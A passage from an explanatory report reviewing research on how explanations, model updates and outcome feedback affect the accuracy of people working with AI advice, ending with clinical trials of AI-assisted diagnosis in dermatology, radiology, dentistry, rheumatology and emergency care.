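Liu and colleagues also tested whether people would catch more mistakes if they could explore the AI's reasoning. The static explanation coloured the features or words that mattered most to the prediction. In the interactive version, participants could change a defendant's age or number of earlier arrests, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed.

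The interactive version did not significantly raise accuracy or lower agreement with wrong predictions, on either familiar or unfamiliar cases. Participants in the two defendant tasks still found it more useful. People in the interactive groups spent about 12 minutes on the task, compared with 7 for the others.

The interactive version may also have drawn people's attention to the wrong features. In the pretrial task, its users were more likely to say that age had influenced their decisions and less likely to mention earlier convictions, which predicted the outcome better. In the reoffending task, they mentioned race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues warn that such tools could strengthen people's existing biases, although race was one of the better predictors in the reoffending dataset.

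This study shows that the AI's accuracy and both rates can change. But no group saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, so we can't calculate a break-even accuracy for either kind of explanation from the results.

### What users learn about the AI's errors

People who work with an AI come to expect mistakes in some cases and not in others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues call this a mental model of the AI's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. A doctor who believes that an AI is reliable for elderly patients will accept its advice about them and check its advice about everyone else. Her performance depends on whether that belief is true.

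Bansal's thesis, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), describes a game built to study this. Crowd workers inspected 100 objects on an assembly line with an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button that always gave the correct answer, but they earned nothing when they used it. Accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin failed.

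In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour did not matter. Workers earned less when the objects had more visible features or when the rule behind the errors was more complicated. They had the most trouble when Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not, and the share making the best choice then stayed close to half throughout the game.

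Two AIs with the same accuracy can therefore produce different team results, because one makes mistakes that users can learn to predict. Language models' mistakes seem hard to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the observation that a model can answer one question correctly and then confidently get a very similar one wrong, sometimes because of a small change in wording.

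#### Users also choose the questions

Users' beliefs about a general-purpose language model affect which questions they ask it, and therefore how accurate it is in use. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees that the weaker model can do only arithmetic asks it nothing else, but she assumes that the stronger one can do all mathematics and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. The weaker model answers every question correctly and the stronger one only two-thirds of them, although the stronger one can answer everything the weaker one can.

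To see how people form such beliefs, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments about whether a model would answer one question correctly, given whether it had answered another correctly. They used these judgments to predict which questions people would trust different models to answer. Larger models did better on those questions when mistakes mattered little, but the largest models did worse when mistakes mattered a lot, because a few good answers made people too confident. GPT-4 was among the models they tested, so the size of the effect may be different today.

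The value of p in the break-even formula should therefore be the AI's accuracy on the questions its users ask, which can differ from its average score on a standard set of questions. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that nobody had yet studied at scale how language models perform when the questions users ask change naturally.

### Updates that add errors where users trust the AI

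Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, pointed out that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make its team less accurate. In their main example, a doctor uses an AI that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital, and she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

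Suppose a model advises a doctor on 1,000 patients and makes 50 errors, all on younger patients. The doctor checks its advice on younger patients, corrects 40 of the errors and never rejects correct advice, so the team gets 990 cases right. The new model makes only 20 errors, but all of them are on elderly patients, whose advice she accepts without checking. The team now gets 980 cases right. The AI's accuracy has risen by three percentage points, but error recovery has fallen from 80% to zero.

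Bansal tested this with the assembly-line game. After 75 of 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so a model that had been wrong about all blue squares might now be wrong only about small ones. For others, it also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right. Scores rose after the first kind of update, but after the second they fell below the level expected with no update and recovered only as workers learned the new pattern. That level was an estimate from earlier games, since no group played all 150 rounds without an update.

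#### Measuring and reducing new errors

The compatibility score is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. Bansal trained models on 200 cases to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, then retrained them on 5,000 and compared the two versions. The larger training set improved every model's AUC, but compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. A model's AUC can rise without an increase in its share of correct yes-or-no answers.

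A developer can raise the score by changing what the model optimises in training. Normally, an error counts the same whether or not the old model made it. Bansal added an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old model had got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

With a larger λ, the new model keeps more of the old model's correct answers. In the three tasks, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but pushing the compatibility score close to 100% made the new model noticeably less accurate.

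An update with a high compatibility score can still make the team perform worse. In the example with 1,000 patients, the new model keeps 930 of the old model's 950 right answers, a score of 98%, but the team gets worse. The score counts every new error equally, but new errors do the most harm on cases that users have stopped checking. Testers should separately count new errors on the cases where users accept the AI's advice most often.

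### Updates to language models

Updates to language models also introduce new errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. These are some of their results:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
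| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +8.2 points | 274 of 999 (27.4%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 points | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |

The losses were largest on tests where the old model had done badly. Qwen2 got only about a third of the MMLU-Pro questions right, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. On multiple-choice questions, the old model tended to have little confidence in the answers that were later lost, so a user who could see that confidence might never have learned to trust them. In programming, the old model's confidence was a much weaker predictor of which answers the new model would lose.

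Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they report, by 1.8 points.

Newer commercial models can be just as unpredictable when the instructions stay the same. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query and compared the grades with those of human judges. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% with one set of instructions, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. They found that some newer models applied the grading criteria more strictly, so lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less capable. A hospital would still have to retest its own tool, because general benchmarks can't show how an update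 will interact with the tool's instructions.

Neither study included users, so they show how often the AI's answers change but not how those changes affect a team. Other work suggests that the effect depends partly on whether people notice the update. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. After the switch, they began to vary the wording of their requests again, much as new users do. But they had chosen the new model, whereas a doctor whose software changes overnight may have no reason to try new ways of using it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that users who can't see how an update has changed a model's reasoning will take longer to correct their expectations and will make avoidable mistakes in the meantime.

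#### The explanation can change too

When a language model writes the explanation, an update can change the explanation as well as the answer. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured how well successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met requirements that were either stated in the instructions or left out. Large drops after an update were almost twice as common for the requirements left out. For example, one minor update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when this wasn't explicitly requested.

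The explanations that worked on LSAT questions commented on all four options because Cohen and colleagues had told ChatGPT-5 to do so. If a model covers the alternatives without being instructed to, an update could make it defend only its own answer, even if its accuracy stays the same. The gain and loss measured in the original test would then no longer apply. People might also misjudge the new model's accuracy. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which changes to a system's explanations affected how accurate people thought it was.

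A developer can reduce this risk by listing in the instructions every feature of the explanations that the test relied on, such as covering each option or quoting the evidence. After an update, a tester can run both versions on the same stored cases and compare both the answers and the explanations. If the explanations have changed noticeably, only a new test with users can show how they now affect whether people follow right and wrong advice.

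## Check whether users can learn when the AI is wrong

A doctor who works with the same AI for months may learn which of its recommendations to doubt. Most experiments last a single session, and participants rarely find out which of their decisions were right, so the results can understate how much an explanation helps people who have had practice using it. If participants are shown the right answers but users will rarely see them at work, the results can overstate how much it helps.

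### The pooled record

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 74 papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the team, and together they gave 370 comparisons. Some measured accuracy and others measured errors or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison into a common unit, Hedges' g:

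g = (team's average − comparison average) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread, and g includes a small correction because small samples would otherwise inflate it. A g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 percentage points if the standard deviation is 10 points, and 4.6 if it is 20.

On average, the human-AI teams in the experiments did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). This shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options.

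These averages poorly predict how any particular team will perform. The I² statistic estimates the share of variation between results that reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. It was 97.7% for the comparison with the better member and 93.8% for the comparison with people alone.

One of those differences was which member was stronger. When people were more accurate than the AI, the team beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the team fell short of it, with a g of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the three tasks in an earlier study, which used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy for all three:

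| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. But some of the reversal would occur even if people judged this equally well in both tasks, because there are fewer disagreements in which they would be right to overrule a stronger AI. The seven clinical datasets showed the same reversal.

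Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference. That analysis compares experiments that showed explanations with other experiments that did not, and the two groups also differed in their tasks and participants. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) used only studies that had tested both explained and unexplained AI advice. Across 11 comparisons, explanations improved performance by 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The estimated effect in a new study could range from −0.59 to 0.74, so some explanations may help substantially and others may do substantial harm. The meta-analysis also counted confidence displays as explanations, which makes its estimates harder to apply to explanations alone.

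### Feedback in the pooled studies

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers to see whether participants had had a chance to learn, and found that they usually had not. In the typical experiment, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no outcome feedback (being told the correct answer after deciding). Only ten papers included any feedback, and they supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons.

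Berger and colleagues then compared the results with and without feedback. A positive g means that the team beat its better member.

| Experiments | Comparisons | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

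Explanations were associated with clearly negative results without feedback and positive results with it, although the interval for the positive results includes zero. The analysis gives a 97% probability that, among experiments with explanations, those with feedback did better. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, because explanations let people group cases, and feedback shows them which groups the AI tends to get wrong. Suppose Prescience's alarms are right half the time when they rest mainly on the patient's body mass index, and 90% of the time otherwise. Among 30 alarms, ten of them based mainly on body mass index, an anaesthetist would see about five false alarms in those ten and two in the other 20. Without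 explanations, she would see about seven false alarms but couldn't tell that most of them were based on body mass index.

But the evidence for this is thin. No paper among the 74 varied feedback within an experiment, so the comparison is between different tasks, AIs and participants. The 24 comparisons that combine feedback with explanations come from only four papers, and two of those give little support to the idea that feedback makes explanations useful:

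- *Bansal and colleagues* gave everyone feedback, but their explanations did no better than a confidence display.
- *Alufaisan and colleagues* also gave feedback, in a task about predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Of all the studies that Schemmer and colleagues compared, theirs showed the largest loss from adding explanations.

The Bansal experiment also used an AI about as accurate as its participants, and relative accuracy matters a great deal in the pooled results. To check whether such differences explained the result, Berger and colleagues added relative accuracy and other features of the experiments to their analysis, and the direction of the result did not change. But four papers are too few for such a check to separate the effect of feedback from everything else those papers had in common.

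The 74 papers also predate most experiments with today's language models. The press release on the reanalysis, idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), lists this as an open question.

#### A randomised test

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021), which is not among the 74 papers, did vary feedback and explanations together. Its 1,511 participants estimated how likely couples who had met at speed dating were to want a second date. They first estimated alone, then saw the prediction of a model that was right about 79% of the time and revised their answer. Some also saw an explanation, a bar chart of the factors that most affected either the model's predictions overall or its prediction for that couple. After each couple, half of the participants learned the actual outcome.

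Ahn and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the AI's prediction. Someone who starts at 40%, sees an AI prediction of 80% and settles on 60% has moved halfway, for a score of 0.5. Feedback raised this score by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It reduced people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment and by a non-significant 0.05 in the other. The explanations did not significantly reduce errors, and they did no better with feedback than without it.

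Feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of answers that went past the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. When people had followed the AI and then found that their own first estimate had been closer, they trusted it less on later couples and often went against it. Even an AI that is right 79% of the time will often miss like this, and one miss is weak evidence about the next couple.

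This is better causal evidence than the pooled comparison, but it comes from only ten scored couples per person, and a bar chart about a couple's ratings gives the reader little to check. The result doesn't show whether feedback over hundreds of cases would teach people to use a more informative explanation.

### Why feedback at work teaches less

Berger and colleagues note that people learn well when feedback is accurate and prompt, and when something visible in each case predicts the outcome. Daily work often lacks one of these conditions.

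Late feedback can make it harder for users to learn when the AI is wrong. A doctor who predicts that a patient will return to hospital may wait weeks to find out, and by then she has made many other decisions. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this problem with a naval battle game. Participants divided five aircraft between attack and defence, with one AI advising on attack and another on defence. They decided once a minute for up to seven minutes, and each decision affected what they faced next. After a bad game, they often changed decisions that had little to do with the loss, and tended to blame one of the two AIs. The analysis included only 26 people, so the study is more useful as an example of the problem than as a measurement of it.

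Even when users learn outcomes promptly, chance makes it hard to notice a change in the AI's accuracy. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. In 30 cases, a user would see about nine errors instead of six, a difference that chance alone often produces. Someone who kept careful records would need about 140 outcomes to have a good chance of detecting the change, and most users keep no records.

*Missing feedback.* A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, and a court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have committed a crime if released. If the AI wrongly recommends refusing a loan or release and the user agrees, nobody sees the mistake.

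An anaesthetist finds out within five minutes whether the patient's oxygen has fallen, but her own actions can hide whether an alarm was right. Suppose 60 of 100 alarms are right, meaning that oxygen would fall if nobody acted. She adjusts the patient's breathing every time and prevents 45 of those 60 falls. She then sees 15 falls and 85 cases without one, and she can't tell which 40 of the 85 were false alarms and which 45 were falls she prevented. If she counts all 85 as false alarms, she will think the alarms are right 15% of the time instead of 60%, and if she credits all 85 to her own actions, she will never notice the false alarms. All-clears are easier to learn from, because she usually does nothing after one and sees any fall that follows.

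### An assistant that was always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tests what people learn with the clearest possible feedback and with none. In its third experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then received advice from a language model on five of the questions. For some students, the model argued for the correct answer on all of the first four, and for others it argued for the wrong answer on all four. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer.

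The researchers also randomly assigned half the students to see the correct answer after each question. Separately, they randomly assigned half to discuss each question with the model, while the others saw only one line giving the model's answer without reasons. The table gives the share of students who abandoned their correct answer on the fifth question.

| Advice and record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
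|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Answer only, always right | 25% | 19% |
| Answer only, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, students followed a model with a bad record far less than one with a good record. Without feedback, the record made no significant difference. The students did resist some false claims. In the first four conversations without feedback, the model persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when its claim was true and 48% when it was false. But these students did not come to distrust the model, seemingly because they needed someone to confirm that it had been wrong.

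Feedback also taught students to trust a model that then misled them. After discussing the questions with a model that was right four times, 67% of students who received feedback gave up a correct answer they were very sure of, compared with 38% of those who received none. They had learned how often the model was right in general, which does not help in spotting the one case where it is wrong.

The conversations worked like explanations because they added reasons to a bare answer. They made students more likely to accept the wrong answer whether the record was good or bad, and with or without feedback. The record's effect on the share of students who switched was not significantly larger with a conversation than with only an answer. These results don't support the view that feedback turns explanations into an advantage. However, the advice on the fifth question was always wrong, so the experiment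 can't show how the conversations would have affected acceptance of right advice.

### Physicians who saw the outcomes

In the student experiment, feedback was enough to make people wary of a bad assistant. But in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found that physicians kept following a useless AI classification even though they saw every patient's outcome.

The two experiments included 223 physicians in all. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were uninformative because the drug was equally effective in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

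The table's rows for recovery with and without the drug show the rates that Vinas and colleagues programmed. The overall recovery rates follow from those rates and from how often the physicians gave the drug.

| | Effective drug, "high" label | Effective drug, "low" label | Useless drug, "high" label | Useless drug, "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
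| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Overall recovery | 65% | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The labels strongly affected treatment and ratings. When the drug was effective, each physician withheld it from about 13 of the 30 patients with the "low" label, so between six and seven fewer patients recovered. When the drug was useless, physicians still rated its effectiveness well above zero for both groups. Physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 for reliability after seeing all 60 patients.

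#### Why the students adjusted and the physicians did not

Expertise is probably not the reason, because Vinas and colleagues had earlier run the same kind of task with members of the public, who made the same mistakes as the physicians. Other differences between the two designs matter more.

The students could see each error because the screen showed a different answer from the model's, four times in a row. A physician couldn't tell from any single patient that a label was wrong. If a patient labeled "low" recovered after taking the drug, that didn't contradict the AI, because the label meant only that recovery was less likely. To find the error, the physician had to keep separate counts for treated and untreated patients under each label and compare the recovery rates.

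The physicians' own choices also made the labels look right. With the effective drug, they treated more of the patients with the "high" label, so 65% of those patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others. Someone who remembered only which group had done better would conclude that the AI was correct. Seeing the error required comparing only the treated patients, and an average physician treated just 27 with one label and 17 with the other. Recovery rates in groups that small can differ by more than 25 percentage points by chance, so a physician who began by trusting the AI had some reason to keep trusting it.

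This excuse does not apply to the useless drug. Patients with the two labels recovered equally often overall, and about 13 of the 19 untreated patients with the "low" label got better. The physicians had plenty of evidence that the drug did nothing, but still gave it an average rating of 47 for that group. Vinas and colleagues attribute such ratings partly to an illusion of causality, in which people credit a treatment they often give for recoveries that often happen anyway.

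The physicians also had less reason to be suspicious than the students. The instructions in the student experiments warned that the advisor might sometimes be wrong, and the students had already answered every question themselves. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and nobody told them whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been sensible given how little the physicians knew. Real doctors also know their patients' histories, which gives them other reasons to doubt a label.

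The physician experiments also can't show how much physicians learned from seeing outcomes. Every group saw them, and the published treatment rates are averages over all 60 patients, so they don't show change over time. Physicians might have followed the labels even more closely at the start, or without feedback. When the drug was effective, their average rating of it was almost exactly right for the "low" group, and their whole error came from overrating it for the other group.

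Together, the two studies suggest that people adjust when someone tells them plainly that a recommendation was wrong, but do much worse when they have to infer it from rates that their own decisions have distorted. Neither study establishes how an explanation would affect learning from outcomes in a hospital.

### Find out what users will be able to learn

Before release, a hospital can list each kind of advice the AI gives and check whether the person who made the decision will learn the outcome, how soon, and whether the decision changes that outcome. With Prescience, anaesthetists would soon see if an all-clear was wrong, because trusting it doesn't change the outcome. But acting on an alarm can prevent the problem it predicted, so when nothing goes wrong they can't tell whether the alarm was false. They are therefore unlikely to discover false alarms on their own, however long they use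 the tool.

Training could give anaesthetists the missing feedback. If the AI first runs during operations with nobody seeing its predictions, the records will show what happened after each alarm without anyone responding to it. Anaesthetists will still have acted on their own observations, so some correct alarms will look false, but far fewer than if they had also responded to the AI. They could then practise on these cases and see the outcome after each one.

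The practice should group the AI's errors by something the user can recognise, such as the factor that contributed most to the alarm. An overall accuracy figure might only teach people to trust a good AI in every case, as the students with feedback did. The practice also needs to include enough errors for users to learn from. If the AI is right 80% of the time, 30 cases contain about six errors, too few to reveal a pattern across several kinds of case.

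People also have to learn their own accuracy, because they are choosing between the AI's answer and their own. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave participants no feedback and found no overall learning. It proposes experiments that compare feedback on the AI's accuracy with feedback on both the AI's and the participant's. A hospital could give its doctors both kinds by recording their first judgments during practice and showing them whether they or the AI had been right in each disagreement.

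The hospital can test whether any of this works with a given explanation by giving outcome feedback to a random half of the participants, with and without the explanation. It should then compare error recovery on later cases, without feedback for anyone. If the explanation helps only people who have practised with feedback, the hospital has to provide that practice along with the tool.

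## Compare the result with trials among professionals

Most of the evidence on explanations comes from paid online participants, who rarely know the subject and have no other work waiting. Their results may not apply to trained doctors in the middle of a shift. Several trials among clinicians came out in 2026, but they made different comparisons. Some tested the same advice with and without an explanation. Others compared doctors who had an AI with doctors who didn't, which can't isolate the effect of the explanation. Almost all used stored cases instead of live patients.

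### Skin disease: lay people and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested four displays on people with and without medical training. In the first experiment, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Every display gave the AI's prediction and confidence, and three added an explanation. The table shows the change in people's accuracy with the AI's help, in percentage points.

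| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation moved people towards the AI's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong, and the written explanation moved them most. Bansal and colleagues had found the same pattern with beer reviews. Compared with the prediction and confidence alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. It therefore improves accuracy overall if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, and this AI was right 83% of the time. But if accepting a wrong recommendation is four times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the threshold rises to 84%, and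 the explanation does slightly more harm than good. Both thresholds are rough, because the overall differences among the four displays were not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI was right about 79% of the time, and its help raised their accuracy by an average of 21.5 points. The gain was 25.8 points when they saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, and 17.7 when they also saw a written explanation. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that clinicians did best without any explanation. That was true in this sample, but the 95% interval for the effect of adding the written explanation runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain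 of 4.4.

Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues also conclude from this that physicians resist bad advice. But accuracy could not have fallen much, because the physicians together saw about 380 wrong predictions and, at their unaided accuracy, would have got only about 44 of those cases right, or 11 for each display. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one has also followed bad advice, but her accuracy stays the same.

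The same problem affects the comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues classed people as "deferential" if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong, and found more of them among the students. This definition also includes people who reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a 74% chance of being classed as deferential. So the students may have deferred more, or they may just have known less dermatology.

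Two other studies of clinicians measured the effect of explanations separately from the effect of the AI's advice. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations increased clinicians' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses, but the diagnoses were no more accurate than with unexplained advice. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* describes a three-stage test in which ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from images. The model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7 before they saw any explanation.

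### Annotated brain scans

A head scan gives the doctor a better chance to check the AI, because she can look at the spot where it suspects bleeding if the AI marks it. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) tested such annotations with 125 clinicians from ten countries. Each clinician read 50 scans in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with its answer and annotations.

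*The Lancet Digital Health* later published the trial. According to Yesil Science's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026), the participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians, and the AI was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84, with a 95% interval of 1.49 to 2.28. With such advice, a doctor who is right 80% of the time without help would be right about 88% of the time.

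The 1.84 compares annotated advice with no AI, so it includes any effect the advice would have had without annotations. It also covers only the cases in which the AI was right. A hospital that already shows the AI's answer needs to know how annotated advice compares with plain advice on all 50 scans.

Gaube and colleagues report that annotations reduced under-reliance and helped most on difficult scans that contained a bleed. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about checking, since a mark on the scan directs the doctor to something she has learned to recognise. An AI that misses a bleed has nothing to mark, so annotations probably do less to expose such errors.

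The paper's main conclusion is that under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance. The mix of cases may explain part of this. With 40 right recommendations and ten wrong ones, a doctor who rejects 10% of the right ones and accepts 30% of the wrong ones makes four errors from under-reliance and three from over-reliance. A hospital with a less accurate AI could find the opposite. Still, the result agrees with the seven clinical datasets, in which clinicians often overruled an AI that was right.

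### Trials of AI against no AI

AI help did not make dentists more accurate in a trial published in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*. According to Yesil Science's *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 60 dental faculty members and 62 students examined X-rays for bone loss where the roots of a tooth divide. The 41 people without AI were right 87.8% of the time. Accuracy was 84.0% among the 40 who saw the AI's marks on the image and 84.4% among the 41 who read its advice as text. These differences were not significant, so the article's title overstates the result.

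Students who saw the marks agreed with wrong advice significantly more often on some difficult cases, including one particular tooth. Each group had only about 20 students, and testing cases individually makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance. The finding matches the result for lay people in the mole experiment, but it needs a larger trial. Faculty members who saw the marks finished less confident than the students did. Nobody saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the trial can compare marks with text but can't show whether either was better than the answer alone.

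AI help can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *Artificial intelligence assisted reader evaluation in acute CT* (2026), readers of head scans found more of the critical abnormalities with an AI but also raised more false alarms. Emergency clinicians with the AI found about as many critical abnormalities as radiologists did without it.

#### Certified diagnostic software

The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system that European regulators have cleared for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians from Germany and Norway diagnosed three written cases of rheumatic disease. Only about a quarter were rheumatologists. All of them first gave a diagnosis without help. Half then used the software. According to the trial's registration on Syfrah, the others could use any resource except language models.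 Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the accuracy at both stages.

| | With the software | With other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis right, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Main diagnosis right, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis among the top three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

If the trial had followed only the physicians with the software, it would have shown a gain of 11 points. But the control group made the same gain with ordinary reference tools. The physicians with the software got 33.3% right, the same as the software alone.

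The time saving is well established (p < 0.001), but the finding that accuracy did not change is much weaker. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy would run from about 14 points worse with the software to 10 points better. The decisions were not independent, because they concerned only three cases, and a different three might have favoured the software or the reference tools.

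The physicians who had the software reported an average confidence of 57% after using it, but only a third of their main diagnoses were right. An exploratory analysis also suggested that they often relied on the software too much. A hospital might accept software that saves almost two minutes per case without changing accuracy, but it should find out whether physicians save that time by searching faster or by checking less.

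An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had the opposite result. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. Those using the model also took longer than the other students, averaging 505 seconds per case compared with 287. They may have used the extra time to question the model's suggestions, which could explain the different result, but the two trials also differed in their participants and software.

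### When doctors stop opening the tool

Doctors in a hospital can leave an AI display closed, whereas everyone assigned to it in a laboratory test sees it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a four-week study of a system called SHAKED in a busy emergency department, where one unit had access to it and a parallel unit did not. The study covered 1,138 patients, according to Yesil Science's *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (2026). Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

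Use also fell within shifts. Each extra hour on duty cut the odds that a physician would open the system by 28%. At that rate, a physician who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. This pattern can't by itself explain the decline over the four weeks, which Yesil Science attributes to fatigue during shifts, because the count of hours on duty restarts with each shift. Physicians may have lost interest as the novelty wore off, or decided that the system helped with only some patients. They were much more likely to open it when consulting radiology.

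Non-use matters to the choice between displays. Let u be the share of cases in which the doctor uses the tool. If the cases in which she uses it are no harder or easier than the rest, then:

accuracy in practice = u × accuracy with the tool + (1 − u) × accuracy without it

The anaesthetist in the earlier example is right 70% of the time alone, 78% with the AI's recommendation and 83% with explanation B. The table applies SHAKED's first and last rates of use to her case.

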